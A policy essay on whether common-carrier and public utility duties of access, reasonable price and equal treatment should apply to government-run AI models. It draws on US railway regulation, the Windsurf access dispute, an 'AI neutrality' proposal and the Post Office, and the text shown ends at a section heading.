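# Public utility duties and government-run AI models: access, price and equal treatment

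## Common carriers, public utilities and state-run AI models

Public utility duties are legal obligations on businesses whose services people cannot easily do without. Railways, postal services, telephone companies and power suppliers have long had to accept every customer, charge reasonable prices and treat similar customers equally. Governments have begun to supply general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, draft text and write computer code on request. South Korea's AI for All programme aims to give the whole population free access, and Swiss public institutions have published Apertus, a model that anyone can download. Legislators and courts shaped the older duties around tracks, wires and pipes, and it is far from clear which of them suit state-provided models.

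### Carriers, utilities and state enterprises

A common carrier is a business that carries any lawful goods or messages for anyone who asks, on equal terms. A public utility supplies an essential service and has legal duties regarding service, price and fairness, whoever owns it. A state enterprise is a government-owned body that sells a service to the public or provides it free.

"Common carrier" and "public utility" refer to sets of duties, while "state enterprise" refers only to ownership, so the categories overlap. A power company with private shareholders is a public utility but not a state enterprise, and a railway can be all three. A state enterprise can supply an essential service without being subject to the regulator that oversees private suppliers. In much of the United States, the state commission that approves private power companies' prices has no authority over the prices of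 city-owned ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sets its prices through its own board. The usual justification is that voters already control the owner. However, voters with a complaint about a state enterprise may have to wait for an election, whereas customers of a private utility can take a complaint to a commission and cite a published rule. Public ownership of an AI model would not, by itself, give anyone a right to use it.

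### Why the law imposes duties

The oldest ground for a duty to serve the public is "holding out". Under English common law, an innkeeper, ferryman or carrier who had opened his trade to the public had to take any traveller who could pay, if he had room. The duty arose from the trader's own conduct, so a merchant who carried only his own goods, or those of a few chosen clients, did not have it. This ground is easy to apply to a government that announces a service for the whole population, but an operator can easily avoid it by announcing a narrower service.

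American courts added a broader ground in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The Illinois legislature had capped the price of storing grain in Chicago's elevators, the huge warehouses through which Midwestern grain passed on its way east. The owners of one elevator business argued that the cap took their property without due process of law. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that private property becomes "affected with a public interest" once its owner uses it in a way that matters to the community at large. A handful of firms controlled the elevators, and farmers and traders shipping grain through Chicago had to pay them. The phrase has no clear limit, since most businesses matter to the community somehow, and in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) the Court stopped treating such businesses as a fixed category.

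Economists supplied a more exact test: whether an industry is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can meet the whole demand more cheaply than two or more could. Water mains are the standard example, because a second set under the same street would double the digging without serving any more households. In a natural monopoly, competition cannot hold prices down, so regulation has to. Another ground for regulation is that a service is essential, which depends on what happens to people who go without it. The two grounds often apply to the same industry, but not always. Bread is essential even though many bakers compete to sell it, and a ski lift can be the only one on its mountain without being essential.

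Lawyers have never had a formula for deciding which industries count as public utilities, and *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the test as one of family resemblance. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, calls the field the law of networks, platforms and utilities. Besides water and power, he lists airlines, banks, broadcasters, wharves, slaughterhouses, property insurers and blacksmiths who shod horses among the industries it has covered. These industries tend to share several features. Their customers mostly want the service as a means to something else. They sell services rather than goods, and customers depend on the provider because they cannot stockpile a service or buy it second-hand. Competition is usually weakened by natural monopoly, by a market with room for only a few firms, or by network effects, where a service grows more valuable as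 more people join it. Some firms hold what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, because switching costs too much or because a particular group of users has nowhere else to go. In other industries the firms have to connect with one another, as national postal services do.

An AI model fits parts of this description well. It is a means to other ends, since people use it to write letters, check contracts or build other software. It is a service when users send questions to somebody else's computers, but much less so when they can download the model and keep it. The evidence on competition is disputed. Some legal scholars see natural monopoly in parts of the industry, while free-market writers see unusually lively competition. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues for extending public utility law to rented computing, but concedes that nobody has successfully applied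 it to a new industry in decades.

Lawmakers' aims in regulating these industries matter as much as the features the industries shared. Sitaraman sorts the aims into industrial policy (building a reliable, integrated system across a whole territory), fair commercial practice (no monopoly pricing, no favouritism between similar users) and social goals such as universal access and the prevention of oligarchy. Several of these aims protect businesses from other businesses or speed an industry's growth, which is one reason he rejects the view that utility law holds back development. A government that provides a model has to decide which aims it is pursuing, because they call for different rules. For example, a service built to help start-ups needs stable terms for heavy commercial users, while one built for universal access can give each person a fairly small amount of use.

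### The three duties

Three duties recur across these industries.

- **Access:** the operator must accept everyone who asks and meets its published conditions.
- **Price:** the operator must charge no more than a reasonable price.
- **Non-discrimination:** the operator must give similarly situated customers the same terms unless it has a reason, such as a difference in cost, to do otherwise.

The operator here is whoever runs the service day to day, which may be a ministry, a state enterprise or a contractor.

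Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that open-access rules need equal-pricing rules, because a firm required to serve everyone could still exclude an unwelcome customer by quoting a prohibitively high price. The traditional tool for this was the tariff, a list of prices and conditions that the firm had to file, publish and follow. In some industries regulators also set the prices, low enough to stop a monopolist from restricting output and high enough to provide a reasonable return on invested capital.

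A free service can still have these problems. Its operator can limit each person to a few questions a day, or give some users a stronger model than others. Quotas and differences in quality then restrict access as price does elsewhere, so a duty of equal treatment has to cover them too.

### How a model reaches its users

Supplying an AI model involves two main costs. The first is training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts and answers well. Training costs the same whether one person or fifty million people later use the model. The second is running the model, which takes computing time and electricity for every answer.

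Suppliers meter that use in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 300-word question with a 900-word answer comes to about 1,600 tokens. If each of 50 million residents asked ten such questions a day, the service would process 800 billion tokens daily. At an illustrative cost of one dollar per million tokens, that is $800,000 a day, or a little under $300 million a year, excluding training. The actual cost depends heavily on the model, and tasks in which a model works by itself for hours use far more tokens than a chat does. Because the cost rises with use, a promise of free access for everyone needs to state how much use it covers.

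Narechania and Sitaraman describe the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing (data centres that rent out processing), models, and the applications people use. In their example, ChatGPT at the time used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, which needed chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A government can enter at any layer, but a duty placed on one layer may fail if a supplier in a lower layer refuses service. A ministry that promises a chatbot to all residents likewise cannot keep that promise if its cloud supplier runs short of capacity.

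Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the operator's computers and receive the answer. The operator can count the tokens, charge for them, slow the traffic or close the account. With open weights, the developer instead publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The publisher then has no queue to manage or customers to refuse, and it has no practical way to withdraw the model. Users without suitable machines still need somebody to run it for them.

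### Four forms of state provision

A state can train or adapt a model and run it itself. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposed a US federal agency, Centers for AI Services, that would build general-purpose models and offer them to all US consumers at a "reasonable and reliable cost", leaving most specialised products to private firms. When the state runs the model, it controls everything a public utility duty could regulate: who can use it, what they pay and how it answers.

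A government can also pay private operators to run a service for the public. The 2024 proposal allowed for this, since a public insurer does not own every hospital. The contractor's duties then come from the contract, and the contractor decides anything the ministry forgot to include, such as the rules for closing accounts.

A third option is to publish the model's weights, as Switzerland did with Apertus. The state pays for training, and others run the model. An access duty would then bind almost no one, because the state has no customers.

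Lastly, a government can buy subscriptions to a commercial product and give them to residents. This is the quickest option and gives the state the least control. Officials choose who receives an account, but the supplier's ordinary terms of use govern how it may be used and when the supplier may suspend it. If the supplier raises its price at renewal, the state must pay or leave its residents without the service.

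Other writers classify public AI differently. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) outlined several possibilities: a public option for language models, a national AI agency modelled on a health service, or library-like bodies that would give the public access to many models and help in using them. Sitaraman and Karun Parek compared nine governments in 2025 and, according to the Economic Security Project's *Public Options*, found four patterns: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Their categories reflect how close a state is to its companies. The four forms above differ in who can refuse a user, which is a more useful distinction for questions of duty. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* notes that some approaches are more likely to entrench monopolies, while others are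 more likely to build a government's own capacity and reduce its dependence on contractors.

### Where a model differs from a network

The most important difference is that a model composes its answers, whereas a telephone company carries the caller's words and adds none of its own. A rule that the company must carry all lawful calls alike therefore makes sense. A model's operator influences every answer, because people choose the training data and decide which answers to reward or discourage. Sanders and colleagues cite these decisions, including whose interests come first when developers try to limit harm, as the reason for public control over them. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, considers much the same list in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He concludes that government should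 stay away because whoever held power could make the model trust one newspaper over another. Both accept that whoever controls a model can shape its answers, and this matters for utility law. An operator could fully satisfy the duty of non-discrimination by giving every resident the same model, price and quota, and still give them all slanted answers.

Each use of a model also consumes scarce computing. By contrast, one more user on a road at night or an idle telephone line costs almost nothing. Electricity is more like a model, since every kilowatt-hour takes fuel or capacity, but power companies can plan around fairly regular daily and seasonal demand. Demand for a model can jump when a new feature arrives, and Nighohossian notes that scarce high-end chips already sell at a premium. Sanders and colleagues included how to share access when demand exceeds capacity among the ethical decisions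 that a public model would force into public view. A provider can still have a duty to serve everyone under scarcity, but it has to be a duty to serve everyone some defined amount, with a published rule for what happens when capacity runs out.

AI models change within months, so one that was among the best available when a ministry signed the contract may be well behind before the service opens. Household electricity supply changes little from one decade to the next, so a regulator can spend a year deciding its price. In reply to the general worry that AI moves too fast for regulation, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the basic technology and the structure of the supply chain are relatively stable even while products improve quickly. That seems a good answer for rules about market structure, such as a ban on cloud companies favouring their own models. It helps less with universal service,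 which guarantees a *defined* service at an affordable price. A definition that names a particular model will become outdated, and one that requires the best model on the market commits the treasury to a price it does not control.

Finally, operators need some power to refuse dangerous uses. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the AI developer Anthropic on criminals and foreign state-sponsored groups that had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Carriers have always had some right to turn away hazardous cargo, and Narechania and Sitaraman accept limited exceptions to the rule of open access. A railway can set conditions based on what a crate contains, but a model's operator may receive the same chemistry question from a student preparing for an exam and from someone planning an attack. Any exception wide enough to stop the attacker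 will sometimes stop the student, so the operator's power to refuse has to be broader than a railway's. This strengthens the case for publishing the grounds for refusal and hearing appeals.

### The case for and against public AI

By 2026, proposals for a larger state role in AI had moved from academic papers into American party politics. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies, and the columnist Ezra Klein proposed a government-developed model to compete with private ones. Much of the debate since then has treated these two different ideas as the same.

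Sitaraman treats utility law as a set of tools that a government chooses from according to the layer and the problem. His earlier work with Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests several. They would bar cloud companies from competing in the layers above them, since a firm that sells both computing and models has reason to favour its own models. Where separation is not available, they would require equal access and public prices. They rank this second because a regulator must then detect unequal treatment case by case, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. They also favour public options, which are publicly provided services that exist beside private ones at a set price and put pressure on them by giving customers an alternative. All these measures would be set in advance, which they expect to work better than lawsuits brought after a few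 firms have gained control.

Others at Vanderbilt have extended the programme. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's papers, includes a January 2026 proposal by Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan for "AI neutrality". Start-ups depend on models from a few companies, which can therefore choose which start-ups succeed, so they want a fairness rule like the one net neutrality placed on internet providers. The rule would bind private companies, and would apply to a state's own model only if the legislature said so.

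*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), argues that public institutions should build and run AI models under democratic control, as a baseline that private companies must match or beat to win business. They disagree in part with the senator, and prefer this public option to government ownership of shares because a government that profits when AI companies grow will want them to grow, even if that harms workers or users. They cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not appear to have made those companies greener. They say the fund has also made the Norwegian state slower to act on climate. They would use taxes to share the wealth. They also distinguish public AI from "sovereign AI", a label they warn technology companies use to sell domestic infrastructure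 to governments without giving the public any control over it. By November, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, had made fair and universal access one of the aims of a platform for the Democratic Party.

They write that Apertus, their own example, does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests, though they praise its transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law. A public option puts pressure on private firms only if customers would switch to it. A much weaker model can show that lawful training data and open documentation are feasible, which may help a regulator who wants to require them, but it is unlikely to hold down prices for difficult work.

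Free-market writers made the opposing case in the same week of June 2026. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank in Washington, warns of four dangers: officials would choose technologies in place of competition, firms would court politicians instead of customers, the United States would fall behind foreign rivals, and governments would gain power over speech. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines, concluded that it could not be fixed and helped to abolish it. Thierer also cites OECD reports that found state enterprises prone to political interference, unclear responsibility and patronage.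 His current example is US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant. Thierer sees this as a sign of what officials could do to a model's answers, though some readers will see a state protecting a service that people needed.

Thierer argues mostly against nationalisation and equity stakes, and on those he is closer to Sanders and Schneier than either side acknowledges. He rejects government shareholding outright. Sanders and Schneier don't go that far, but they also warn that it ties the state's interests to those of the companies, and both sides would prefer taxes. Thierer's free-speech argument is strongest against a government monopoly. It is somewhat weaker against a public model when people can use a dozen private ones instead, though a free official service with tens of millions of users would have plenty of influence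 even without a monopoly.

Nighohossian argues against the public option. He thinks a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and points to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and to the billions that the US tax agency needed to update its systems. It would also be expensive, he argues, because the state would bid for the same chips and engineers as the richest companies in history and would let politics decide where the data centres went. Sanders and colleagues had already answered part of this. They noted that federal agencies run space observatories and particle colliders, and that although the Webb telescope came in decades late and billions over budget, private firms have such failures too. These examples show that a government can master difficult technology, but a language model would lose its usefulness during a delay that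 left the value of Webb's science intact. Sanders and colleagues also estimated that a public model would need roughly the staff and budget of the federal standards institute, which has 3,400 employees and $1.65 billion a year. That estimate dates from early 2024, and competing has become more expensive since.

The objection about obsolescence applies mainly to a state that trains its own model from scratch. A government that buys subscriptions, or pays private operators and lets them replace the model as better ones appear, largely avoids this problem but becomes dependent on its suppliers. The political objection is harder to avoid, because all four forms leave officials some influence over a product that writes answers, even if only through the choice of supplier. Writers on the left share this worry. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership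 alone could leave elites in control of the technology. Sanders and colleagues concede that a public AI agency would be created amid political change, and insist that nobody can remove a technology people use daily every four to eight years.

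## Railways: equal terms for equal customers

Equal treatment has the fullest legal record of the three duties, much of it from American railways. A nineteenth-century railway paid for its track, bridges and stations before it carried any freight, so most of its costs stayed the same however much it moved. Any price above the small extra cost of another carload was therefore worth accepting where several lines competed for traffic, but a line with no rival could charge as much as local farmers and merchants would pay.

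Large shippers used the competition to bargain for rebates, in which the railway billed them at the ordinary rate and quietly returned part of the money. Some also obtained drawbacks, which were payments out of what the railway had collected from their competitors. In 1885 an Ohio railway agreed to carry Standard Oil's petroleum for 10 cents a barrel, charge the independent refiner George Rice 35 cents, and give Standard 25 of Rice's 35 cents. Small shippers could hardly contest such deals because they had no way of seeing what their competitors paid.

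High charges for short hauls caused as much anger. The Wabash railway charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. State legislatures had tried to stop such pricing in the 1870s under pressure from the Granger movement, an organisation of farmers. But the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* describes the state commissions as ineffective and sometimes corrupt. In 1886 the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law that the Wabash had broken, because only Congress could regulate trade between states. Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act* the following February.

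### The rules of 1887

The Act covered railways that carried passengers or goods across state lines, and it created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee them. Section 1 required every charge to be "reasonable and just" but gave no method for calculating a reasonable charge, a problem that electricity regulators later had to solve.

Under Section 2, a railway committed unjust discrimination if it used any "special rate, rebate, drawback, or other device" to charge one customer more or less than another for the same service. This rule applied only to "like and contemporaneous" services provided "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".

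A railway can also favour a customer without charging him less, for instance by sending him the first empty wagons at harvest time. Section 3 therefore banned any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, company, place or type of traffic. It also required railways to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but they did not have to let rivals use their tracks or terminals.

Section 4, the long-and-short-haul clause, barred railways from charging more in total for a shorter journey than for a longer one that included it, again under substantially similar circumstances. The clause applied to the total charge, so a railway could still charge more per mile for the shorter journey. The Commission could grant exceptions.

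Section 6 made railways print their tariffs in large type, keep copies at every station and file them with the Commission. Railways had to give ten days' public notice of a price increase, but a cut could take effect at once if they posted it immediately. They had to charge exactly the price in the tariff. This gave shippers a published price to check their bills against, which they needed before they could use any of the other rules.

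### Why enforcement failed, and the repairs

The Commission could investigate a railway and order it to stop violating the Act, but it could not enforce the order. It had to ask a federal court to do that, and the court could fine a disobedient railway up to $500 a day. The Act required judges to accept the Commission's findings unless the railway disproved them. In practice, railways held back evidence until they reached court, and judges reconsidered the facts. Between 1887 and 1905, the Supreme Court sided with the railways in fifteen of sixteen cases under the Act.

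Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings in 1897 did particular damage to railway regulation. One held that the Commission could condemn a past rate but not set a future one, so a railway that lost could cut its rate slightly and charge that until the next complaint. The other, *ICC v. Alabama Midland*, held that competition could itself make the circumstances of a long haul and a short haul dissimilar. Railways usually charged less for the long haul because they faced competition at the far end, so this exception covered most of what Congress had meant to ban.

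Secret rebates were also hard to prove because only the railway that paid a rebate and the shipper who received it knew about it. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a grain dealer's refusal to tell a grand jury whether he had received any rebates, because the law gave him too little protection against prosecution. Even when prosecutors learned of a low price, they had to find a second customer who had paid more for a similar service at about the same time.

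The Elkins Act of 1903 removed the need for that comparison. As Fetter notes in *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, a single shipment below the published rate became a violation. Shippers who accepted rebates became liable too. Many railway managers welcomed the law, because rebates had cost them a good deal of revenue. Favouritism continued in other forms, and Parsons (1906) devoted chapters to substitutes for rebates, including denying fair facilities.

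The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission set maximum rates after a complaint, and made its orders binding unless a court suspended them. The Commission also gained power to order switch connections, according to an annotated text of *The Interstate Commerce Act*, so a railway could no longer shut out a shipper by refusing to connect his siding to its line. In 1910 Congress removed the words about similar circumstances from Section 4, which closed most of the loophole that *Alabama Midland* had created.

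The Hepburn Act also addressed a problem that equal prices could not solve. Several railways owned coal mines and carried coal for independent mines too. If such a railway raised its freight rate for everyone, the extra money its own mine paid stayed within the same business, while the independent mine lost it. The Act's "commodities clause" therefore barred railways from carrying goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. Narechania and Sitaraman cite this clause as a precedent for their proposal to separate cloud computing from AI models. The line between the railway and mining businesses proved hard to draw. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could carry coal for a mining company whose shares it owned, provided the two companies were genuinely separate.

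### Who is similarly situated

Many disputes under the Act were about which differences between customers justified different treatment. Cost was the safest reason for charging a different price, and competition was a more limited one. In *Alabama Midland* the Court accepted competition as a reason for treating two places differently under Sections 3 and 4, but not for charging two shippers different prices for the same journey under Section 2. By that standard, even a credible threat to move to another supplier would not justify giving an AI developer a private discount.

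Other cases involved less obvious differences. In a dispute recorded by Justia, New York merchants complained that some shippers paid as little as half the regular rate to Chicago. The railways were giving the low rates to imported goods, which could have reached the West by other ports, and in 1896 the Supreme Court told the Commission to take that into account. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a railway carted goods free from its station to the business district, just over a mile away. OpenJurist's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Detroit* records a ruling that this free delivery broke the long-and-short-haul clause. A later ruling in the dispute, also on OpenJurist, accepted that a long-standing local custom could count as a differing circumstance. That seems generous to the railway, since many unfair practices are old. The earlier ruling is more useful for AI, where a supplier can favour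 a customer with free credits, early access to a new model or the loan of an engineer while still charging the published price.

The main test of volume discounts came in 1892, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *ICC v. Baltimore & Ohio R. Co.* The railway sold a party ticket for ten or more people travelling together, at a lower price per head than a lone passenger paid for the same trip. The Court found neither unjust discrimination nor undue preference. Anyone who could gather ten travellers could buy the ticket. In freight, regulators accepted a lower rate for a full carload, which takes less handling per ton than a mixed one. They were much more doubtful about discounts on a shipper's total tonnage over a year, because a carload costs about as much to move whether the shipper sends one or a thousand.

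A volume discount is therefore defensible if the operator publishes it, gives it to every customer who reaches the threshold and can show a cost saving. A threshold that only one customer can reach is suspect even if it is in the published tariff.

### One dollar or $1.40

Suppose an operator charges developer B its published standard price of $1.40 per million tokens but charges developer A only $1.00. If each uses 10 billion tokens a month, A's monthly bill is $10,000 and B's is $14,000, a large gap for two start-ups selling similar products.

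A might use the model only at night. Suppose 60 cents of the $1.40 pays for chips and buildings, which the operator has to size for its busiest hour. Night-time work adds nothing to that peak, so the operator could charge A 40 cents less and still cover the costs A causes.

A might also use batch processing, in which a customer submits work in bulk and accepts the answers hours later, so the operator can run the work whenever machines are idle. If the published batch price is 70 cents per million tokens, a developer who sends four-sevenths of its tokens this way pays 40 cents for that part of each million and 60 cents for the rest, or $1.00 in total.

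Many applications send the same long instructions with every request, and the operator can store the model's intermediate calculations for that text instead of repeating them. If stored tokens cost 14 cents per million, a developer whose traffic is about 32 per cent repeated text pays an average of $1.00 per million tokens.

In each case B could get A's price by using the service in the same way. Now suppose that A and B send the same kind of work at the same hours, and the operator owns a tenth of A. A's discount reflects no saving, and the operator recovers part of it through its shares. The discount is just as unjustified if A's founder raised money for the minister's election campaign. Charging both developers $1.40 but giving A's requests priority would not solve the problem.

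A promise to buy a fixed quantity for a year is harder to judge. It helps the operator decide how many chips to order, but it may not be worth 40 cents per million tokens. A young company with uncertain sales also can't safely make that promise.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sold a tool that writes and edits software using AI models from several companies. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. About a month later Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that develops the Claude models, cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Windsurf complained that it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay (*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025, now on the website of its later owner, Cognition). It ended direct access to the models for free accounts and looked for capacity from other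 suppliers.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and he said computing capacity was short. A shortage can justify cutting every customer's share or serving customers in a published order, but it does not explain why one customer in particular lost access. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that the rival coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to the newer Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. These tools are the obvious comparison for a "similarly situated" test.

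Later events also suggest that ownership mattered more than capacity. The OpenAI deal collapsed, and in mid-July Cognition, the maker of Devin, announced that it was buying Windsurf. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

Railway law gives Anthropic a better defence than the capacity argument. Section 3 never obliged a railway to lend its tracks to a rival railway, and a model supplier could reasonably compare OpenAI to a rival railway. However, Windsurf was still an independent company, and its main business was a tool that ran on other companies' models. It also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic was like a railway that owned a coal mine and carried coal for competing mines. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep OpenAI from getting text generated by Claude. A contract term that barred every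 customer from passing on such text would have addressed this with less harm to Windsurf.

American antitrust law does little to help a company in this position. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a 2009 Supreme Court case in which internet providers accused AT&T of selling them wholesale lines at high prices while undercutting them with its own retail service. The Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them wholesale. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) likewise predicts that antitrust law will not resolve the conflict, and describes a ban on unreasonable discrimination as promising.

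### The AI neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) sets out the most developed version of such a ban, with Windsurf as its main case. Its market figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Measured by spending on model APIs, Anthropic had 40 per cent of the market, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. In coding, the three largest models had 86 per cent.

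OpenAI had held half the API market at the end of 2023, and sceptics say such rapid changes of leader keep suppliers in check. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each company exploits its position during the months it leads. A start-up can fail in that time, and they think small leads may compound into lasting ones. Their argument is strongest for applications that depend on a single model. Windsurf offered several models, but some of its users still left for competitors when Claude became scarce.

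Ramzanali and Rajan also answer more practical objections. Open-weight models give developers an alternative, but some popular ones come with licences that could reintroduce favouritism. Suppliers could still refuse criminals, slow down spammers and charge more for faster service, provided the service tiers did not themselves discriminate unreasonably. Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to legislate rather than leave the matter to existing institutions, because they expect a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule to end up in litigation, antitrust suits to proceed slowly against one company at a time, and voluntary promises to be weak.

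Others doubt that the older rules transfer so easily. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warns against mechanically copying policies designed for the large technology platforms. The European Commission has decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI services, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) report in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. In the US, the idea was still a proposal in July, when Ramzanali asked a Senate subcommittee to consider it (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

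The model legislation in *AI Neutrality* follows the railway rules closely. Its main clause bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated customers", along with undue preference for any person or class of persons. This wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which borrowed it from the 1887 Act. The legislation adds things a model supplier can manipulate, such as free trials, speed, limits on the number of requests, reliability and access to new versions. The ban covers a supplier's treatment of its own applications and of companies linked to it by investment or partnership.

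Specific prohibitions would stop a supplier from favouring its affiliates when computing is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using an application's confidential business information to compete with it. These provisions would have made it very hard for Anthropic to single out Windsurf, and Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut the company off. The provisions contain no exception like the railway one for rivals' use of tracks, so OpenAI might be able to demand access to Claude unless a court found that it was not similarly situated.

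The text does not define "similarly situated", so the courts would have to decide what it means, a question that occupied railway lawyers for decades. It sets no minimum size for a supplier, and it defines a foundation model, the trained model on which applications run, broadly enough to include an ordinary spam filter. One exception seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it says that nothing in the law requires a supplier to protect against fraud or other illegal activity, but the drafters presumably meant that nothing prevents a supplier from doing so.

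The publication rules are also weaker than those of 1887. A supplier would have to post its prices, discounts, service-quality policies and grounds for refusal on its website, but it would not have to give notice of an increase, and no clause expressly binds it to the posted price. Windsurf's complaint was largely about notice. Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a sample and leave enforcement to a fuller bill, which could assign it to the FTC, another agency, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The early years of the Interstate Commerce Commission suggest that the choice of enforcer will matter at least as much as the wording of the ban.

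### When the operator is the government

The proposal does not mention state operators. It applies to a "person" as defined in the Clayton Antitrust Act, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the US Postal Service was not a person subject to antitrust law. A federal agency running its own model would probably be exempt too, while a company running the same model under contract would be covered. People who use a free public service may also not count as the "customers" the proposal protects, so a legislature would have to name both them and the public operator.

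The operator's motives also change when a government runs the models. A private supplier that favours some customers usually does so to make money, so the proposal's list of affiliations consists mostly of financial ties. An official may do so to protect a colleague's project or punish an opponent, without having any investment that a register would record.

Suppose a health ministry has built an appointment assistant on the state's model, and a private company sells clinics a competing one. When computing capacity runs short, the operator slows the company's requests but not the ministry's. The 1887 Act would have done little to help the company, because Congress let railways carry goods free or at reduced rates for federal, state and city governments. That exemption was tolerable when government was one customer among many, but ministries could account for much of the traffic on a state-run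 model.

An older telegraph rule suits this case better. Ramzanali told the Senate that Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted a first-come, first-served rule in 1846, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". Government messages could go first in "great public emergencies". A state AI operator could likewise reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services under a published rule, and handle requests from the ministry's appointment assistant in the order they arrive, like everyone else's.

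Governments will also want to give some users better terms for social reasons, such as free tokens for schools. The 1887 Act allowed railways to charge charities less. Such a concession is defensible when the law defines the group in advance and everyone in it gets the same terms, but it is much harder to defend when a minister picks which schools benefit.

The coal-mine problem arises again if the company that runs the public model also sells applications built on it, because it can give its own products new versions a few weeks early. Equal-treatment rules would forbid this, but an outsider might never detect it. Ramzanali and Rajan report that the FTC found a large cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for advanced chips in order to serve an AI developer that was its partner. A government can prevent the conflict more simply than a regulator of private firms can, by refusing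 to hire an operator that sells applications on the same model. It may then receive fewer bids, since the largest AI companies both run models and sell applications built on them.

The most serious case is a government closing a critic's account, such as that of a newspaper that used the state's model to search leaked documents. American free-speech law would give the newspaper a claim, but it would have to prove why officials acted. An exception in the neutrality proposal could make this harder, because it lets a supplier refuse any organisation that the federal government has listed as a national security, intelligence or law enforcement risk. A private supplier doesn't control that list, but a government could add the newspaper to it and then cite the listing as its reason for closing the account.

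Officials have already used a security label in a dispute with an AI company. Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* reports that after Anthropic refused a Pentagon request, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and the Pentagon contracted with OpenAI. Anthropic was a supplier to the government, and a user of a state-run model would have far less power to resist such a label. A safer exception would require officials to give evidence to someone outside the operator's chain of command before closing an account on security grounds, or promptly afterwards in an emergency.

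The 1887 Act tried to keep its commissioners independent by forbidding them to own railway shares and allowing no more than three of the five to come from one party. If the state runs the model, a conflict of interest is more likely to come from the regulator's own employer, so the regulator should not answer to the ministry that runs it. Section 13 of the Act also barred the Commission from dismissing a complaint merely because the complainant had suffered no direct damage. The same rule would help users who are afraid to complain about a service they depend on, because a press association or consumer group could challenge the closure of a user's account.

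## The Post Office: universal service run by the state

The post is a closer precedent than the railways for a state-provided AI model, because governments have carried the public's letters themselves for centuries, while railway law mostly protected customers from private companies. Sanders and colleagues made this comparison when they proposed a public AI option, which they thought could guarantee universal access as the federal postal system does. The United States Postal Service is an independent agency within the executive branch, and a separate body, the Postal Regulatory Commission, oversees its prices and hears complaints.

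### The statutory duties

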